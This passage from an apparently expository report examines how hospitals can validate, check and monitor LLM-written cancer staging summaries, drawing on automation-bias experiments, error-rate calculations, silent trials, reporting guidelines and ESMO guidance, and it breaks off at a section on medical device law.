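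The table applies the US wording to four women whose tumours have all invaded the parametrium but have not reached the pelvic wall or the lower vagina.

| Other findings | FIGO 2014 | FIGO 2018 | Within the indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | IIB | IIB | No |
| Pelvic node metastasis on a scan | IIB | IIIC1r | No |
| Kidney blocked by the tumour | IIIB | IIIB | Yes |
| Kidney blocked and pelvic node metastasis on a scan | IIIB | IIIC1r | Yes |

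The woman in the worked case is in the second row. A doctor or a program that matched "stage IIIC1r" to "stage III to IVA" would wrongly conclude that the indication covers her. The second and fourth women have the same FIGO 2018 stage but different answers, so nobody can tell from that code alone whether the indication covers a patient. The checker has to go back to the findings for the kidneys, the vagina and the pelvic organs, which is another reason to list every finding.

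The restriction reflects the results of the trial behind the approval, which enrolled 1,060 people. Adding pembrolizumab reduced the risk of progression or death by about 41% in the 599 who had FIGO 2014 stage III–IVA cancer. The rest had stage IB2–IIB cancer with positive nodes, like the woman in the worked case. HMP Global Learning Network reports a hazard ratio for progression-free survival of 0.91 in this group, which is close to no effect.

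A doctor may still prescribe a drug outside its indication, but the tumour board should know when this is the case. Labels change, so the checker should read the current official label each time and not rely on wording stored in the AI system.

### How often doctors accept wrong advice

The procedure works only if the person doing it notices the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the record, makes this less likely. Several experiments have measured this bias by giving doctors advice the researchers knew was wrong.

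*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

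| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger. The model's age matters little here because researchers planted the errors.

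In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

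The most relevant cases for a staging check are those in which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctors abandoned the right answer in 17 of these 48 cases (35%).

The figure is worse across all 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, with 61 (66%) ending in a wrong answer. In 44 of the 92, the doctor's answer was already wrong before they saw CORA's advice, and none of those 44 ended right. CORA therefore didn't cause all 61 errors, but a checker who doesn't know the answer can't correct its mistakes, and the same questions may be hard for both.

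The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a stronger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
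|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. Other work also finds that experience helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast imaging cases, a higher level of training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), though only 20 residents took part. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong AI output more often. These findings matter for hospitals that give the check to the most junior doctor on the team.

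The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Clinicians may therefore defer less on staging than on mammogram ratings, since staging has written rules and a mammogram rating depends on judgement. However, checking a finding about one node in a long record may be just as hard.

By contrast, one result from ordinary care suggests that doctors weren't simply copying a chatbot's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it, and the classifier did hardly better than chance. But the comparison tests for a general change in the notes, so it would not detect a few doctors accepting a few wrong statements. Measuring that requires errors that have been planted or independently identified.

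None of these experiments used staging summaries. A hospital can measure how often its usual checkers miss errors by planting some in past patients' summaries, including omissions such as a missing iliac node, and having the checkers review those summaries under normal working conditions.

### Errors that remain after the check

The number of wrong stages left after a check depends on two rates:

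remaining errors = system error rate × share of errors that checkers miss

This assumes that checkers miss the same share of every kind of error, replace each error they notice with the right stage, and never change a right stage to a wrong one.

The table takes its system error rates from Martín-Noguerol and Luna's best results on MRI reports, which were 195 wrong stages per 1,000 women with cervical cancer and 94 per 1,000 with endometrial cancer. The miss rates come from the experiments above.

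| Share missed | Who missed it | Wrong stages left per 1,000, cervical | Wrong stages left per 1,000, endometrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Doctors in the CORA study whose first answer was right | 68 | 33 |
| 55% | Very experienced radiologists | 107 | 52 |
| 66% | All doctors in the CORA study | 129 | 62 |
| 80% | Inexperienced radiologists | 156 | 75 |

These figures are rough because the miss rates come from skin disease and mammograms. The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than a good staging system would give. When errors are rare, checkers may grow less alert and miss a larger share. But a checker who follows a written procedure will probably do better than a doctor who glances at a suggestion.

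By the same formula, if a hospital wants no more than 1% of women to have a wrong stage after the check, its checkers can miss only about 5% of the errors in the cervical example and 11% in the endometrial one. Every group in the table missed far more than that, so improving the system is as important as improving the check. Halving the system's error rate doubles the share of errors that checkers can miss while still meeting the 1% target.

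The third assumption is the weakest. In the CORA study, the doctors gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt CORA's. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of cases, while the doctors who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews this literature, describes three randomised trials in which doctors with an AI system did not automatically outperform the system alone.

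This is a serious argument against relying on a quick human review. It is weaker for a FIGO stage, because the checker can cite a sentence in a report and a line in a table. A hospital can guard against needless changes by requiring that evidence for every correction, as in the entry about the iliac node.

### What might help checkers

Judging before seeing the AI's answer is the simplest remedy, and the check above uses it for the stage, but it is not enough on its own. The doctors in the CORA study all judged first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much judging first helped. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, compared the two orders, and with both, doctors did better than with conventional resources. Judging first also has a practical benefit, because the software can save the checker's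 stage before revealing its own. If the checker then changes it, the record shows the change and the software can prompt for a reason.

Links from each statement to its source save time, but the CORA study suggests they carry a risk. Doctors in the study rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
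| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A supportive citation helped doctors accept good advice and seems to have made bad advice more convincing. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and a doctor who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely to rate its citation as supportive. The groups of 23 and 25 were also small.

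The cervical case shows how this could happen in staging. The MRI report supported every statement in the woman's summary, so each link would have led to a confirming sentence, but none could have led to the node, which the summary didn't mention. A link should therefore open the whole report with the sentence highlighted, and the screen should list the inputs for which the system found nothing.

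Explanations written by the AI system have a poor record. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

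There is better evidence for flags that direct attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4–13.9).

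That is encouraging, but the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. It also used LLMs to judge the advice, and Fox and colleagues found that LLM graders are much worse at noticing omissions than false statements. A green light beside the summary in the worked case might have been worse than no light.

The tumour board assistant built in Rome uses a different kind of flag, based on comparing a patient's reports with each other. According to *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Smart Virtual Assistant in Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer*, language software turns the reports of the MRI, the examination under anaesthesia and the PET-CT into a table of features, such as invasion of the parametria, the bladder and each third of the vagina. A decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, then predicts the stage and gives a score. The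 score is low when the tests conflict (66% in one example). The board can discuss low-scoring patients first, open the table to see where the tests differ and view the original reports side by side.

This design suits a meeting with many patients and little time, but it shows the board a predicted stage before the findings and the reports, the reverse of the order recommended above. The evidence for the assistant is thin. The model reached 94% accuracy on the 96 patients used to build it, and its developers report 93% on 13 new patients. One error in 13 would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67–99%. The developers did not test whether the alert changed any decision or caught any error.

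The assistant also predicts stages under FIGO 2009, in which pelvic node involvement doesn't change the stage. It would give the woman in the worked case stage IIB, which is correct under that edition but not under FIGO 2018. Its alert might not help her either, because her reports don't conflict and the error arose between the MRI report and the summary.

The paper contains the kind of error that a check should catch. Its text describes an example patient whose bladder is involved on both MRI and examination, and whose rectovaginal septum (the tissue between the rectum and the vagina) is involved on examination but not on MRI. The table for the same patient shows that the bladder is clear on both tests and the septum is involved on MRI but not on examination. Bladder involvement could make the cancer stage IVA, and only the original reports could show which version is right.

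How much a second reader could help depends on how many errors each reader misses. If two checkers each miss 35% of errors independently, together they miss about 12%, and the wrong cervical stages left per 1,000 fall from 68 to 24. If each misses 80%, together they still miss 64%. Readers who have both seen the same AI stage are unlikely to miss errors independently, so the second reader should receive the reports without the summary or the first reader's answer. None of the trials above tested this arrangement. A tumour board can come close to it when the radiologist reviews the scans before the meeting and states the node status aloud.

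Only indirect evidence supports giving checkers protected time. People defer more when checking is difficult, so a checker with three minutes per patient will probably defer more than one with ten. But the doctors in the trial in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and more than 12 minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Extra time is useful if the checker spends it reading the reports.

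### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Even if a clinician has to open every report and work out the stage again, a summary can save time by linking to the reports. Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to prepare a case by hand, 12 to find the right reports and eight to read them and assign the stage. If the summary has working links, the doctor might spend two minutes on it instead of 12 searching, then eight on the check, which saves ten minutes. Without links, the doctor still has to search for the reports, so the summary adds two minutes.

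Applying the staging rules takes little of the checking time. In Cheng and colleagues' test, specialists using the staging application needed about 80 seconds per pathology report. The checker spends most of the effort finding and reading the reports, which is also how they can find a lymph node that the summary omitted.

A hospital can shorten the check by limiting it to the staging inputs and the few facts that could change treatment, such as earlier radiotherapy. These need a full check in every patient, but the rest of the text can carry a label saying that nobody has verified it. The checker can leave a finding until last if it can't change the stage. For example, if a biopsy has proved that a cervical cancer has invaded the lining of the bladder, only distant spread could raise the stage further, so the exact size of the tumour can wait.

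Checking only some of the patients saves more time but leaves more errors, and the hospital can calculate how many. If checkers review half of the 1,000 women with cervical cancer, chosen at random, and miss 35% of the errors in that half, 132 wrong stages remain, compared with 68 if they review all the women. Choosing the patients for whom the system reports low confidence would be better than choosing at random only if errors are more common among those patients. This is doubtful for a system such as EndoGov, which can report full confidence in a result based on an estimated molecular class.

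Some hospitals will find that a proper check takes up all the time the AI system saves. They could still have the clinician stage the case first, as now, and use the system as a second opinion, with the tumour board looking closely at cases where the two differ. This would not catch a node that both had overlooked, and reviewing disagreements would take extra time. In Goh and colleagues' randomised trial of treatment decisions, also described in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. A hospital that uses a staging system this way should expect staging to improve but should not count on saving time in meetings.

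## Evidence needed before a summary may inform treatment

After a hospital has tested a staging system on past patients and trained people to check each summary, it still has to decide whether the summaries may influence treatment. The evidence for that decision comes in six steps, each generally slower and more expensive than the one before.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
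| Retrospective test on past patients | How often the output is wrong on known cases | Whether the system copes with today's records |
| External validation at other hospitals | Whether accuracy holds up with other laboratories, report styles and patients | Whether it will hold up at a hospital that took no part |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on current patients, using the reports available on the day | What clinicians would do with the output |
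| Study of clinicians with and without the system | Whether people stage more accurately with it | Whether they would do the same in a busy clinic |
| Supervised use | New hazards, time taken and how often clinicians correct the output | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomised trial or stepped introduction | Whether the system changes treatment decisions or outcomes | Whether the next version of the model would have the same effect |

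### How far gynaecological systems have got

Most published tests of LLMs in gynaecological cancer are still at the first step, retrospective testing. Martín-Noguerol and Luna used past MRI reports, and all 12 studies in Rosati and colleagues' review were retrospective. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) is also retrospective and covers 242 cases from a tumour board in Adana, Turkey. ChatGPT-5 received a typed summary of each case that included the FIGO stage, so the study tests treatment advice and not staging.

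Its most useful result came from entering every case three times on the same day, each time in a new conversation. ChatGPT's core recommendation was the same all three times in only 90 cases (37.2%). In the other 152, the most common differences were in drug treatment (33.6%) and surgery (23.0%). Two oncologists who didn't know the source of each recommendation marked the board's advice only about four points out of 100 higher than ChatGPT's, so the average marks gave little sign of this inconsistency. An acceptance test that repeats each case should therefore count a severe error in any run as a failure.

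Some gynaecological systems have undergone external validation. EndoGov's accuracy fell by ten percentage points on a second research collection, and other groups have tested ENDORISK in Brno and Tübingen. For image models, *Application of artificial intelligence in assisting treatment of gynecologic tumors*, a systematic review, found external validation in nine of ten studies on endometrial cancer, although one validation set had only 63 patients. The models it describes make predictions about muscle invasion, survival or side effects, for example, and none produces a staging summary.

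Cheng and colleagues carried out the fourth step by comparing clinicians with and without a staging application. Their application is a calculator, and people enter the findings themselves, so the result doesn't show what happens when software also reads the record.

Evidence from current patients is harder to find. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological oncology, lists "few prospective workflow studies" among the weaknesses of research on endometrial cancer. In another specialty, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a prospective study in which researchers gave two small LLMs the registration details of consenting patients before the board met. Similar gynaecological studies may be under way or unpublished. A hospital should therefore search trial registries and ask the supplier before concluding that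 a product has no prospective evidence.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the system processes current patients' records, but the people treating them don't see the output. *The silent trial* shows why this is worth doing even after a good retrospective result. It describes a model built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing and 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side affected and the format of the images all differed from the original data. After correction for these differences, the AUC was 0.85–0.91 in two independent silent trial datasets.

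A staging system could fail in the same way if the pathology department adopted a new report template. A silent trial would reveal this if the hospital ran it as follows:

1. Fix the model version, prompt, rules and FIGO edition for the whole trial.
2. Include every eligible woman, and record each case where the system produces nothing.
3. Run the system when clinicians would need the summary, such as the day before the tumour board. Running it weeks later would give it reports that the board didn't have.
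4. Store the output where the treating team can't open it.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the output set the reference stage, first from the reports available that day and later from the final pathology.
6. Compare the findings, stage, risk group and any treatment suggestion separately, and trace each error to its cause.

The hospital must also decide what to do if the silent output is right and the board is wrong, for example if the system lists a necrotic pelvic node that everyone else has overlooked. Withholding the finding would protect the trial but could harm the woman. A clinician outside the treating team should review serious disagreements before treatment starts and alert the team to any real error. The trial report should count these alerts, because they change what happens to patients. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, raises the related concern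 that doctors treating one group in a randomised trial might not receive useful information.

There is no agreed way to run or report a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in methods and measures. An international group, CANAIRI, is writing guidance. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's view that hospitals need local evidence of performance, equity and safety. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, told mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

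Hospitals can already use silent trials to make practical decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which radiologists couldn't see the AI output. The results helped the team choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

### From silent output to treatment decisions

Even if AI summaries prove accurate in a silent trial, where clinicians don't see them, staging may still be wrong in practice because clinicians may accept the errors that remain. A hospital that plants errors in summaries to test whether clinicians catch them can extend the test by having clinicians stage some past cases with the AI summary and some without. Clinicians should have a staging calculator in both conditions. Otherwise, the hospital may credit the LLM with an improvement that this much simpler tool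 would have given.

In supervised use, a named clinician completes the full check on each summary before the tumour board sees it. The hospital can start with a pilot in one clinic, covering one type of cancer. It should record every correction, the time taken and any decision that a summary changed, and decide in advance which results would stop the pilot.

Only a comparison with patients treated without the system can show whether it improves care. Randomising individual women is difficult because the same tumour board would discuss both groups and could apply what it learned from the summaries to women in the control group. Researchers can instead randomise whole boards, or introduce the system to hospitals one after another in random order. In a staggered introduction, each hospital provides results from before and after it starts using the system. The different start dates help to separate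 the system's effect from other changes over the same period, such as a new treatment guideline.

These trials are large. If 5% of women leave the board with a wrong stage, a trial would need about 900 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and more if it randomised whole boards. A trial of survival would take years, and the supplier might replace the model before it ended. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials first, with an outcome that is quick to measure and closely linked to the one that matters. For staging, this could be the share of women whose indicated treatment is wrong.

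### Whether summarising needs a trial

Many people would accept the need for trials of a system that recommends chemotherapy, but not of one that only condenses reports. Doctors already rely on junior colleagues' summaries, which nobody has tested in a trial. LLMs also seem to summarise better than they advise. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, a study of data from several institutions, clinicians rated the case summaries 3.57–4.59 out of 5 on average and the recommendations 2.0–3.6. Asoglu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 is better suited to preparing summaries and checklists than to recommending treatment, although they didn't test its summaries or checklists.

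Requiring trials would also go far beyond current practice. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% had links to a registered prospective trial. However, the rarity of such trials does not show that they are unnecessary.

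A summary can change treatment without making a recommendation. If it leaves out a pelvic node, the board may plan surgery for a woman who needs chemoradiotherapy. Good average ratings don't rule out such omissions, and automatic scoring is a poor substitute for clinical review. In the tumour board study, correlations between automatic scores and clinicians' judgements were about 0.2 for parts of the summarising task, compared with 0.6 for recommendations.

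The evidence needed should depend on what the summary contains and how the hospital uses it. For dated extracts with links to the full reports, a retrospective test, a silent trial and regular audits are probably enough if clinicians still read the reports. If the summary states a FIGO stage or risk group, the hospital should also test how its clinicians respond when that stage or group is wrong. If it suggests treatment, the hospital needs a randomised or stepped comparison before claiming that the suggestions improve care. Summarising is no longer low-risk if the hospital lets doctors skip the original reports, even when the text is the same.

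### Setting limits from harm

Because only about 10% of women with endometrial cancer have node metastases, a system could miss them in 30% of those women and still assign the right stage to 97% of all women with the disease. That system would meet a 95% accuracy target, so the hospital needs to set a separate limit on how often the system makes each type of error that could change treatment.

One way is to start from the number of women whom the hospital is prepared to let reach a treatment decision with that error:

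highest acceptable error rate = tolerated share of all women / (share at risk of the error × share of errors that checkers miss)

Suppose a hospital will accept a missed node metastasis in no more than one of every 1,000 women after clinicians check the summaries. If 10% of the women have node metastases and clinicians miss 35% of the system's errors, the system may miss the metastasis in at most about 2.9% of the women who have one (0.001 / (0.10 × 0.35)).

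The table gives example limits on how often each type of error may occur in a summary written after surgery for endometrial cancer. The last column gives the smallest number of women on whom the system must be tested, without making that error, to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is within the limit.

| Error | Possible harm | Women to test | Limit | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
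| Node metastasis missed | No chemotherapy or radiotherapy when she needs them | Those with a node metastasis | 3% | 100 |
| Abnormal p53 missed | No chemotherapy or radiotherapy when she needs them | Those with a p53 abnormal tumour that has invaded the muscle | 3% | 100 |
| Missing test reported as normal | Nobody orders a test that could change her treatment | Those with a test missing | 3% | 100 |
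| Earlier pelvic radiotherapy left out | More radiotherapy to tissue that may not tolerate it | Those with earlier pelvic radiotherapy | 3% | 100 |
| Substantial LVSI recorded as focal | Less radiotherapy than the guideline recommends | Those with substantial LVSI | 5% | 60 |
| POLE mutation missed | Radiotherapy or chemotherapy that she doesn't need | Those with a POLE mutation | 5% | 60 |

These limits are examples, and another hospital could reasonably choose stricter ones. Clinicians and patients should agree on the limits before anyone sees the results, because they may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever error rate the system achieved.

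One woman can count towards several rows, but a hospital would still need about 1,000 consecutive patients to find 100 with node metastases. At 200 patients a year, this would take five years. The hospital can instead search its past records for node-positive women and use the silent trial to check that the system performs similarly on current patients.

### The rule of three

The numbers in the last column come from the 3/n limit for a test without severe errors, known as the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible is the one at which this probability is 5%:

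(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

When a study finds no severe errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. With no severe errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, or two severe errors a year at a hospital that stages 200 women annually. The 99% limit uses 4.6 instead of 3, which gives a rate of about 1.5%.

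The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they detect only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with a true severe-error rate of 2%. Running 100 reports three times each is a good test of consistency, but it doesn't add patients, so the sample size is still 100.

The upper limit on the true rate of severe errors rises with each one the test finds. With 300 cases, the limit is about 1.6% if the test finds one severe error, 2.1% if it finds two and 2.6% if it finds three.

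Good systems will also often fail a small test that allows no errors. If the limit is 3%, a system with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 37% chance of passing a 100-case test of this kind. A test of 305 cases that allows up to four errors still enforces the 3% limit, but the same system would pass it about 81% of the time. The hospital should choose the sample size and the number of allowed errors together, before the test begins.

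### Separate results for rare groups

Results for women with POLE-mutated tumours need to be reported separately because there are so few of these women. If they make up 3% of the patients and the system gets every one wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only three points. The harm formula can hide the same problem. POLE mutations occurred in five of the 211 women in Ferrari and colleagues' cohort (2.4%). If a hospital tolerated two missed mutations per 1,000 women after checking, the formula would allow the system to miss 24% of the mutations. A second limit on the proportion missed within this group, such as the 5% in the table, prevents this.

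A consecutive series is an inefficient way to find women with POLE mutations. At the rate Ferrari and colleagues reported, a hospital would need about 2,500 patients to find 60. The mutation was more common in EndoGov's main dataset, at 48 of 541 patients, but at that rate the hospital would still need nearly 700. None of those 48 cases failed the test with false high-risk features, but by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

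Several hospitals could pool their cases and publish the results for each hospital as well as the total. If they still have too few POLE-mutated tumours, the system can refer each one to a clinician without assigning a risk group. The same approach suits stage IA3 tumours and those with more than one molecular feature. The hospital should also compare error rates by age, ethnicity, language of the record and referring hospital, because a system may read one laboratory's reports much less accurately than another's.

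### ESMO's guidance on language models

The main cancer-specific guidance on large language models (LLMs) is the European Society for Medical Oncology's *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), known as ELCAP. A panel of 20 experts wrote it after a literature review and a Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft statements over several rounds. ELCAP divides LLMs into three types by who uses them. The table is based on the summary in *Safe use of large language models in oncology* (2025) from NCT/UCC Dresden, where several of the ELCAP authors work.

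| Type | Examples | What ELCAP asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1: for patients | Chatbots for education or symptoms | Supervised care pathways, clear routes to a clinician, data protection |
| 2: for clinicians | Decision support, documentation, translation | Formal validation, openness about limitations, human accountability for decisions |
| 3: in the background | Data extraction, automated summaries, matching patients to trials | Testing before use, monitoring for bias and changes in performance, institutional governance, fresh validation when processes or data sources change |

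A staging summary is type 3 when software writes it overnight from the electronic record, and it is also type 2 (decision support) when an oncologist uses it to choose treatment. The hospital should then meet both sets of requirements. If it also sends a version to the patient, the type 1 requirements apply too.

A named clinician needs to remain responsible for each decision and know where the system is weak. The institution needs to pay for tests and monitoring, and repeat the validation when, for example, the laboratory changes its report format. Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology* adds that clinicians should know when background systems are running. Otherwise, a doctor might mistake an automated staging summary for a colleague's work.

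Miriam Koopman warns in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that missing data can lead an LLM to invent clinical details. A validation that included only complete records would miss this danger.

ELCAP covers assistive systems that work under human oversight. EndoGov probably fits this description, even though it uses "agents", if a clinician reviews each result. A system that ordered a POLE test by itself would fall outside that scope, and ELCAP says such systems need separate guidance. ELCAP is expert consensus, so following it doesn't show that a particular system is safe. The hospital still has to set the error limits and sample sizes for "formal validation".

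### What study reports should contain

Reporting guidelines help a buyer find out what researchers did. Three of them cover different steps in the sequence.

| Guideline | Type of study | Details to look for in a staging study |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or evaluation of an LLM | Model name and version, date of use for closed models, prompts and settings, missing data, types of error, assessors' qualifications and agreement |
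| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real clinicians and patients | Intended users, current practice, place in the care pathway, safety, human factors |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | Algorithm version, handling of poor or missing inputs, users' expertise, effect of the output on decisions, analysis of errors |

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. In evaluations like those of MRI reports, researchers must also state the intended level of human oversight and how users should handle poor or missing inputs. If they updated the model during the study, they should report the new results. The date of use is important because a supplier can change a closed model without changing its name.

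The DECIDE-AI checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, which applied it to another specialty. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists the checklist's main concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. A report on supervised use of a staging system should therefore record how often clinicians corrected the summary and why, as well as how often the stage was right.

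*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general rules for trials. One requires researchers to describe any analysis of the system's errors, or to justify not doing one. Others require them to report which input data made a patient ineligible. In a staging trial, this would show whether the researchers left out women with incomplete pathology reports. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the trial protocol.

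*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial reported 90% of the items, but researchers often left out the algorithm version. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether a supplier's trial tested the product now on sale. A fully reported study can still be unsound, for example if it uses the wrong reference standard.

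### Monitoring after introduction

Monitoring starts with a fixed set of test cases that have agreed answers. The hospital reruns the set after every change to the model, prompt, rule engine or guideline, before clinicians see any output from the new version. The set should include the cases most likely to expose errors, such as LVSI in four vessels and in five, a tumour not tested for POLE mutations, a stage IA3 tumour, and a node mentioned in the body of a report but not in its conclusion.

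If any case produces a new severe error, the hospital keeps the old version or stops using the system until someone finds the cause. When FIGO or ESGO changes its rules, clinicians must first update the expected answers. Some cases should stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the system until it passed without improving it for other patients.

The hospital should also rerun the test set on a schedule, because a supplier may change a cloud model without notice. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy organisation, proposes repeating tests on stored data at gradually longer intervals. This would identify unstable devices early and reduce later testing of stable ones.

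Someone has to audit a random sample of current patients' summaries, because fixed test cases can't reveal that the hospital's own records have changed. An audit of 20 summaries a month has about a 77% chance of including at least one severe error if 7% of summaries contain one, but only a 33% chance if 2% do. The hospital therefore needs to combine results over several months. It should also audit the summary of every woman in the rare groups, since a random sample will contain few of them.

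The auditor must restage each case from the reports without seeing the AI summary or the board's stage. Once the board has seen the AI summary, the stage recorded in its minutes is no longer an independent reference.

Incident reports can reveal problems that the audit sample missed. Each one should give the model version, the clinical reports available to the system, its output, the correct answer and any effect on treatment. Clinicians should report errors that they caught as well as those that reached a patient. A fall in incident reports may mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking carefully, and only the blind audit can show which.

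Hospitals have little published experience to guide them on when to switch a system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of work on deployed systems, found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models. A hospital has to write its own criteria, and these would be reasonable ones to start with:

- Suspend the system at once if a severe error has affected treatment, if the model has changed without a retest, or if a new guideline has made its rules out of date.
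- Suspend it if a quarterly audit of 60 summaries finds three or more severe errors. With a true rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of quarters. With a true rate of 5%, it would happen in about 58%.
- Stop showing results for a group, such as POLE-mutated tumours, if the error rate in that group exceeds its limit.
- Withdraw the system permanently if the supplier can't explain or correct a repeated error, or if checking takes more time than the hospital is willing to spend.

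The second rule would still miss many bad quarters, so the hospital should also look at the total over a year. One named person needs the authority to suspend the system without waiting for a committee or the supplier to agree. Clinicians need a staging calculator and enough regular practice to carry on without the AI.

Switching off a faulty version of the system doesn't correct its summaries already in the records. The hospital must be able to list every woman whose summary came from that version, so that clinicians can restage those whose treatment might change. Women still waiting for treatment should come first.

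## What medical device and AI law requires

A hospital that sets error limits and runs a silent trial may be doing more than the law requires. The legal duties depend mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device, which varies by country.

This section considers how the law in three jurisdictions applies to one system. The system reads the pathology, imaging and laboratory reports of women with endometrial cancer and writes summaries like the one for the 62-year-old with stage IBm MMRd cancer. Each summary gives the findings, the FIGO stage, the risk group and a treatment suggestion, and clinicians see it before the tumour board meets.

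| | Is it a medical device? | Evidence owed | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Perhaps not, if clinicians can review the basis of its advice | None before sale if it is not a device | The software must make independent review possible |
| European Union | Yes | A clinical evaluation, which an outside body assesses | From August 2028, suitable design and trained, named people |
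| United Kingdom | Probably | A clinical evaluation, plus a safety case for the NHS | Whatever checks the safety case relies on |

### United States: can the clinician review the basis?

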